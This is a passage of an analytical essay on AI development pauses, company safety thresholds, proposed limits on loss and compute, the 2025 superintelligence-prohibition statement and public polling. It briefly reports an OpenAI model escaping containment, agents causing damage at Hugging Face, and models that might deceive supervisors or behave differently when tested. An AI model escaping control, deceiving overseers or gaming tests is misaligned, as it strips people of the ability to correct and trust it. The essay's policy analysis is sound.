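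A second escape, on 20 September, led to a broader pause. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. It planned to resume after checking its repairs and doing more adversarial testing, and to restart the escaped model's training from scratch. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). They didn't name anyone outside the company who had checked whether it was safe to resume.

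These pauses show that a leading company can stop, at least briefly, while its rivals keep going. They closely resemble the bird flu researchers' moratorium, which the virologists called and ended themselves. In an earlier AI case, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. None of these pauses made a company give up AGI or even a generation of models.

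### Anthropic meets its threshold

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for progress accelerated by AI, which applies if the company either sees or expects the acceleration. The fear is that AI systems could improve their successors faster than people can check them.

On 5 November 2026 METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review that month, it said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. The company said it based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models.

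Anthropic's 2023 policy would have required it to adopt stricter safeguards for models this dangerous or pause, but the 2026 policy allowed it to continue. A week after the announcement, it filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which offered 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each. At those prices, the company itself would raise $56 billion to $62.5 billion.

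In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from an earlier version of the filing that Anthropic's core business plan was to get AI to improve AI. By his reading, the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if this failed. This makes the threshold very awkward, because the ability it covers is the one the company needs to win. A company can remove a dangerous ability like bomb-making, or block the answers, and still sell the model, but it can't easily do that here.

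METR's estimate was valuable because METR had seen internal data. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate safety reason, but any company would also want to hide such information from its competitors, and readers can't tell how much each motive mattered. METR could at least disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions freely.

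The measurements are also getting harder to make. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the length of software task that models can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it more than triples between two tests six months apart, so a company's models could be well below a threshold in one report and far above it in the next.

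### The physicist who left

During the Second World War, many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany would build one first. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat had worked on the bomb in Britain and came to Los Alamos in early 1944. He believed that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using such a weapon. Late that year he learned that the Germans had abandoned their project, so he asked to go home and left by Christmas. Nearly everybody else stayed, and they tested the bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

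Rotblat discussed his colleagues' reasons for staying in a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*. The reason he heard most was scientific curiosity. People wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that most of the scientists, however, were happy to let somebody else decide what to do with their work.

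He was writing about other people's motives forty years later, so he may have judged them too harshly. The war with Japan was still going on, and anyone who had joined to end the war had a reason to stay. In July 1945, 70 of the project's scientists signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard to give Japan a chance to surrender before the bomb was used against it. Still, the original reason for the project was gone, and the work had become interesting, well funded and nearly finished.

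The project also didn't share Rotblat's condition. He recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran it, saying over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. If a scientist joins for one reason and the employer has another, the scientist's condition can lapse without affecting the project. Rotblat even agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so they couldn't follow his example. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he could explain his reasons to millions of people. Some of his former colleagues publicly agreed with him but, like Rotblat's colleagues, they stayed.

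The belief that others will build AGI anyway motivates AI companies much as the fear of a German bomb motivated the Manhattan Project scientists. This belief is much less likely to lapse, because Germany was a single rival that could drop out, whereas an AI company that stopped worrying about Google could still worry about OpenAI or China. Even if the last rival dropped out, the benefits that DeepMind describes would remain a reason to build AGI, much as the war with Japan remained a reason to build the bomb.

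### When a company would keep its promise

Suppose a company reaches the point at which it promised to stop. Stopping would cost it *L* in lost income and position. If it carries on, there is a chance *k* that somebody establishes that it broke its promise, and then it pays a penalty *F*, which includes fines, lost customers and staff who resign. Self-interest will keep the company to its promise only if

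*k* × *F* > *L*.

If stopping would cost a company $10 billion and it has an even chance of getting away with a breach, the penalty would have to exceed $20 billion to deter it on financial grounds alone. Leaders with moral objections to a breach might stop for a smaller penalty, but outsiders can't measure how strong those objections are.

An observable trigger raises *k*, because people can only catch a breach they can see. A judge who doesn't profit if the company carries on also raises *k*, because a company that judges itself can always decide that it hasn't reached the threshold. *F* is the penalty for a breach. Binding rivals as well lowers *L*, because a company that stops doesn't then lose customers to one that hasn't.

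AI companies score badly on *F*. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to follow their published safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum fine is less than one fifty-thousandth of what Anthropic's share sale was expected to raise. The law also lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new one with a justification. Anthropic dropped its pause openly, and investors were buying its shares nine months later, so the damage to its reputation can't have been very large. A promise would be harder to escape if changes took effect only after a year's notice, because the company would have to weaken its rules long before it knew which model they would stop.

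The arrangements for judging whether a company has met its conditions are slightly better. Trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic can elect a majority of its directors. But the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other shareholder matters, and Mowshowitz writes that they can overrule the trust if employees side with them. He also considers the trust more of a general governance body than a safety body. At OpenAI, the leaders who would have to give up a launch can reject their own safety group's advice. METR comes closest to being a judge that doesn't profit, but it can only publish its opinion, and it depends on companies for access.

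In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to improve on this by reporting how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. These reports, together with the outside evaluators that Amodei has promised to admit, would make a breach much easier to detect, but a breach would carry no added penalty unless a government or a contract provided one.

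### A limit that binds everyone

The companies defend weakening their promises by arguing that a careful company that stops alone only lets careless ones take the lead. Anthropic gave this reason in February, saying in effect that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. This is a serious argument against a long halt by one company, but a much weaker one against a short halt. A company that is four months ahead and stops for two is still ahead, and OpenAI stopped twice in 2026 without dropping out of the race.

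In autumn 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic said they would accept a slowdown if others joined. Amodei called for one in September. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman said the shift would have downsides but would be worth it. According to Siddiqui, Altman had also raised the idea of pausing voluntarily alongside rival companies at a staff meeting. Mowshowitz interprets the October filing to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. If every company sets this condition, each can honestly claim to be waiting for the others, so somebody has to turn the offers into an agreement that starts for everyone on the same day.

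In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that such an agreement could measure a language model's loss, among other measures. Before a language model learns to be an assistant, it learns to predict the next fragment of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(*P*), where *P* is the probability it gave to the fragment that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, roughly the number of equally likely fragments the model is choosing between. The Rupture Brief gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, a perplexity of 2.7. Models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1. "We must establish a stopping point," Pachocki said in December. He wants companies to adopt common limits on loss and other measures, and not to cross each one until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough.

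In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company. He published its loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but he found serious problems with loss as a limit. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so a score of 0.8 at OpenAI isn't comparable to a score of 0.8 at Anthropic. Loss also doesn't reflect anything a model learns after the measurement. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. The later o3 scored 149 from roughly the same starting point, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Companies held to a limit on loss would therefore put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". They could also use the time to invent better training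 methods, then improve very quickly once the limit rose.

A limit on the computing power used to train a single model has the opposite weakness. Kaplan writes that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the level at which California's law starts to cover a model. Better methods had contributed more than bigger training runs. But companies also need computing power to discover those methods, so limiting the computing power they use for research as a whole might work better. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define which work such a limit should cover. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest and hardest to cheat, but it would restrict safety research. They propose some exemptions, and would rather count harmless work by mistake than let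 a company relabel capability research as safety research.

Kaplan's condition is that people must avoid letting AI improve itself "without human oversight". This allows AI to improve itself with oversight, which is what Anthropic says it is doing. For some time, people will have to judge whether that oversight is good enough, so it matters who judges. Pachocki would have each company score itself. Kaplan wants outside evaluators to work within the companies. They could tell the public that a company had crossed a limit but could not make it stop.

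## The 2025 Superintelligence Statement: prohibition until conditions are met

The companies' policies let a developer keep building until somebody finds a danger. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2017 Asilomar principles and the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, published a statement proposing the opposite. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and sets two conditions for lifting it: a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in".

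The prohibition would not cover AGI. A company could build a system that matched skilled professionals at most office work and still comply, as long as it went no further, though stopping might be hard if the system could design its own successor. The threshold for superintelligence is also unclear. The text introducing the statement describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most" cognitive tasks. A model could outperform everyone at most tasks years before it did so at nearly all of them, so a regulator would have to choose between the two definitions.

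### Who signed and who didn't

The organisers wanted to show that opposition crosses party lines, and they largely succeeded. The first signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice both signed. Other signatories included a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, two evangelical leaders, the Pope's adviser on AI, and Prince Harry. The statement's website has one count of 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

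The signatories agree less about what should happen afterwards. Bengio talks about how "to safely advance toward superintelligence", and wants scientists to work out how to design systems that can't harm people. The actor Stephen Fry thinks there is no need for superintelligence, and that it would "by definition" be a power nobody could understand or control. If Fry is right, the first condition can never be met. The signatories therefore include people who want superintelligence later and people who never want it, and the two groups would presumably disagree about lifting the prohibition if scientists said they knew how to build it safely.

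Senior leaders of the major AI companies did not sign, as AI News' *Coalition Calls for Ban on Superintelligent AI Development Amid Safety Fears* pointed out. Dario Amodei's later view that stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable would be reason enough not to. In July 2026 he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but it calls only for the means to slow down, so an executive can sign it without giving up a project. Signing the 2025 statement would have meant calling for a law against something some of the companies openly intend to build.

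### Who has to prove what

Suppose a company gives a new model 300 opportunities to deceive its supervisors, and the model takes none of them. If its true rate of deception were 1 per cent, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no deception in 300 tries (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The company can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. To be equally confident that it is below one in a million, the company would need about three million trials without deception. The trials would also have to resemble real use, and the model would have to behave the same way when it detected signs of a test.

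After 300 trials that reveal no danger, a company that stops only when it finds one would go ahead. Under the statement's rule, the company would have to wait, because those trials wouldn't persuade most scientists that a superintelligence was safe.

Which rule is better depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerous, *D* the damage if people build it and it is, and *W* the loss if they wait although it would have been safe. Building has the lower expected loss if

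*p* × *D* < (1 − *p*) × *W*, which means *p* < *W*/(*W* + *D*).

If a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as a needless wait, building is worthwhile at any risk below about 9 per cent. If it would be a thousand times as bad, the limit is about 0.1 per cent. Two regulators who both put the risk at 5 per cent could therefore reach opposite decisions because they disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be compared with a wait. People who want safety proved first generally think the harm from a catastrophe would be enormous. They can add that governments can end a wait at any time but can't undo an extinction, although deaths from curable diseases during the wait are also irreversible.

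Russell says the proposal isn't "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Drug regulation similarly requires a company to show that a new medicine is safe enough before selling it, and hardly anyone calls that a ban on medicine. But a drug company can test its product on a few hundred volunteers before millions of people take it, and nobody knows how to run a small trial of a superintelligence. The statement also requires public support for building superintelligence, which drug regulators don't require for a new drug.

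The second condition, public support, goes well beyond safety. People might accept that a superintelligence would do exactly as it was told and still refuse it, perhaps because they didn't want to lose their jobs or didn't trust whoever would be giving the orders. Everyone would bear the consequences, so it seems fair to ask them. But the statement doesn't specify who would decide whether either condition had been met. It also doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus, which sciences count, or whether 55 per cent of voters in one country would be "strong" support.

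### The same two conditions in genetics

Geneticists have tried a similar rule. In December 2015 scientists from many countries met in Washington to discuss heritable genome editing, or changing the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the child's descendants inherit the change. The organising committee concluded that using it to make a baby would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

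The second condition began to weaken after 14 months. In February 2017 a report by the US National Academies, one of the summit's hosts, concluded that trials for serious inherited diseases might be permissible under strict oversight if couples had no reasonable alternative. The report called for continuing public participation but didn't require a societal consensus first.

In November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, news broke that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had edited the embryos of twin girls, who had already been born. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried, although doctors could already prevent a father from passing on the infection by washing his sperm. A third child was born later. The summit's organisers called his work irresponsible but also said it was time to define a responsible route to clinical trials. In 2019, 18 scientists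 and ethicists responded in *Nature* by calling for a global moratorium. That December, a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

China tightened its law after the births, making it a crime in 2021 to implant an edited human embryo. A 2020 survey of national policies by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, a few of them with exceptions, and that none expressly allowed it. The United States relies on a clause in the annual budget that stops its drug regulator from considering applications to start such pregnancies. The clause lapses unless Congress renews it each year.

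The science still doesn't meet the first condition. Editing an embryo can delete large pieces of a chromosome. It can also leave some cells edited and others not, which a test of a few cells may miss. Newer methods that change single letters of DNA avoid some but not all of this damage. The third summit, in 2023, concluded that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time", and in May 2025 three organisations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium.

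Investors have become interested anyway. In 2025 at least two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced that they would work towards editing embryos to prevent disease. Preventive had raised about $30 million, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Sam Altman was among its backers. The company has promised to establish whether editing is safe before anyone uses it. A start-up can try to meet the summit's first condition through laboratory research, but it can't produce a societal consensus that way.

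So the scientists' own institutions gave up the condition about society first, and one man ignored both conditions within three years. But the restriction as a whole has lasted about a decade, and no other births from edited embryos had come to light by the end of 2025. This is largely because of national laws, many of them older than the summit. Germany, for example, made altering inherited genes a crime in 1990, and Canada did so in 2004. There was also little need for editing, because couples at risk of passing on a disease can usually test their embryos and choose a healthy one.

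A restriction on superintelligence would have to hold much better than the one on heritable genome editing. He Jiankui's breach was terrible for three children and their families, but the rest of the world kept to the restriction. If the people who signed the 2025 statement are right about the danger, a single breach of a restriction on superintelligence could lead to human extinction.

### What Americans tell pollsters

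Most of the evidence about the second condition comes from the United States, and organisations that want stricter rules paid for or published much of it. The Future of Life Institute published *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, to coincide with the statement. *AI Principles* (2026) appears on the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the institute endorsed along with trade unions, Christian groups and PauseAI. The AI Policy Institute, which does research and polling on advanced AI, ran the survey it reports in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported a poll by the firm Data for Progress, and Mousicos (2026) reported a second poll, by Bryson Gillette, in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes from a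 university polling group, the Quinnipiac University Poll.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | How should developers proceed with "superhuman AI"? | 30% never; 34% only once it is confirmed controllable and safe; 16% through normal business or as fast as possible |
| *AI Principles*, February 2026 | 1,004 likely voters | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety, with strong public support? | 69% agree, 9% disagree, 24% unsure |
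| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Should companies hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control? | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same voters | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe? | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI for now and ban superintelligence permanently? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
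| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | 58% oppose |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Adults nationwide | What should US companies do about the pace of AI? (four options) | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down |

In June, more than four in five voters agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they could control it, yet only one in five chose a ban with much the same condition. The ban was broader, since it covered everything more powerful than the models of June 2026. People also tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when pollsters offer no alternative. The standards in the question included safeguards to stop AI from evading human control, so many voters may have thought standards would achieve the same thing as a ban with less disruption. When the only alternative to the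 ban was no regulation, voters chose the ban by 63 per cent to 17.

The February question's wording is closest to the statement's. In total, 69 per cent of voters agreed with it, but only 45 per cent agreed strongly, compared with 69 per cent who strongly agreed that operators must be able to shut powerful systems down quickly. The voters had also just read six pairs of statements for and against stricter limits on AI, on subjects such as human control, monopolies and legal liability, and this may have affected their answers.

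Max Tegmark, then president of the Future of Life Institute, cited the 2025 poll to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Only 5 per cent of respondents said that developers should build it as quickly as possible, but the rest include the roughly 11 per cent who would let companies build it through normal business processes and a larger group who were undecided or ambivalent. The 64 per cent who said never or not yet would support his claim much better, and that figure is still impressive.

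Superintelligence appears to lack strong public support in America, and most people appear to want restrictions, but it is less clear that they want a prohibition. Besides Quinnipiac's result, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Neither result directly measures support for the statement, because someone who wants AI in general to slow down might also want superintelligence forbidden.

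The 2025 poll also suggests that the second condition would be hard to satisfy. If the 30 per cent who said "never" meant it, support could not rise above 70 per cent even if superhuman AI were proved safe, though some of them may change their minds. Most respondents thought that solving major scientific problems (67 per cent) and ending disease, ageing and death (58 per cent) were good reasons to build superhuman AI, while 66 per cent thought the possibility of human extinction was a good reason not to. Regardless of their own preference, 67 per cent expected somebody to build it.

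### Who could say no in late 2026

The declaration in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* repeats the two conditions almost word for word. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026, when they announced a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence permanently, with no condition for lifting the ban. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

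Common Dreams describes the bill as banning systems that can surpass human thinking and resist attempts to shut them down. If the final wording bans only systems that can do both, a developer could say that its superintelligence would never resist, and the government might have to prove otherwise, which would leave the burden of proof where it is now.

In early December, Congress had three other major proposals before it, none yet law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a company could go ahead unless the government found its model dangerous. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would prohibit companies from releasing an advanced model until it was approved. Companies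 could still create one without approval, even though an AI system can do damage before its release, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It comes closest to controlling development itself, but most of its measures wouldn't start for 18 months. At the rate METR measured in November, the length of the software tasks that models can complete would double five times in that time, a 32-fold increase. Public support isn't part of the test in any of the three, except indirectly, because voters elect Congress.

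In September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. Responding for the Future of Life Institute in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) asked governments to require licences, make executives criminally liable, and halt the most dangerous capabilities, in particular AI that improves itself. Under these licences, companies would have to guarantee that a system was controllable and safe both before developing it and before releasing it. Officials could enforce this version of the statement's first condition, but they would still need a way to check the guarantee. Four days later, Brakel (2026) called for immediate limits on AI self-improvement in *We must pressure AI companies*.

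### How to prove something safe without building it

Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asked how anyone could prove that superintelligence was safe without first building it. According to Marketing AI Institute's summary of his argument, if the proof requires building it, a ban conditional on that proof would have to allow an approved institution to do so. A group of governments would probably run that institution, and governments already have armies and police. Ball therefore thinks the ban would lead to the superintelligence it prohibits, controlled by the organisations best placed to abuse it.

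His worry about concentrated power is reasonable, and many signatories share it, though they worry mainly about companies. The rest of his argument counts more against the companies than against the statement. If nobody can know that a superintelligence is safe until it exists, then the first one will be an experiment on everybody, whoever builds it. That is a reason not to build it, or at least to do much more research on weaker systems first. Bengio responds that scientists should find designs they can show to be safe in advance, as engineers do with bridges. Nobody has such a design yet, and if nobody ever finds one, the prohibition would be permanent in practice, which many of its supporters would accept.

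Inspectors would also have to identify a superintelligence before it existed, and developers can't say in advance which training run will produce one. Officials would therefore have to forbid something they could measure, such as training runs above a certain size, but the companies' own scientists have already found ways around each of the obvious measures. A cautious regulator could set the limit low and accept that it would sometimes block harmless systems. That would be a bigger sacrifice than the one-sentence statement implies, and the June poll suggests fewer voters would back it.

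Supporters reply to concerns about lost benefits that people can get most of them from AI tools built for particular problems in health, energy or education. That depends on how much specialised systems can do, which nobody knows. Slowing development would give up less than prohibiting it. In July 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors proposed stretching the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Kokotajlo said a delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence would create. People who expect to die within that decade might still object.

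### If only the careful obey

Opponents of a ban also say that responsible countries would obey it and leave others to build superintelligence. Miotti (2026), who runs the campaign group ControlAI, replies in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, makes the same argument and proposes that Britain ban superintelligence at home first, then recruit other countries.

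No government wants an AI that nobody can control, but a government that believes it could control one might want it very badly. Governments tend to be optimistic about their own weapons, so the shared interest Miotti describes will produce a treaty only if leaders also share his estimate of the danger. A British ban would matter more than most because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google could move the work to California.

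Even a treaty that nearly everyone respected might not last. If ten governments or companies could build a superintelligence, and each had a 2 per cent chance per year of secretly trying, the chance that none of them tried for ten years would be only 13 per cent (0.98¹⁰⁰). But trying would be much harder than it was for He Jiankui, who needed a small team, a fertility clinic and some willing couples. A secret superintelligence project would need an enormous number of chips and the electricity to run them. It couldn't openly raise money from investors or sell early versions to pay for later ones, and any of its engineers could report it. With present methods, a ban that some people broke would probably still delay superintelligence considerably.
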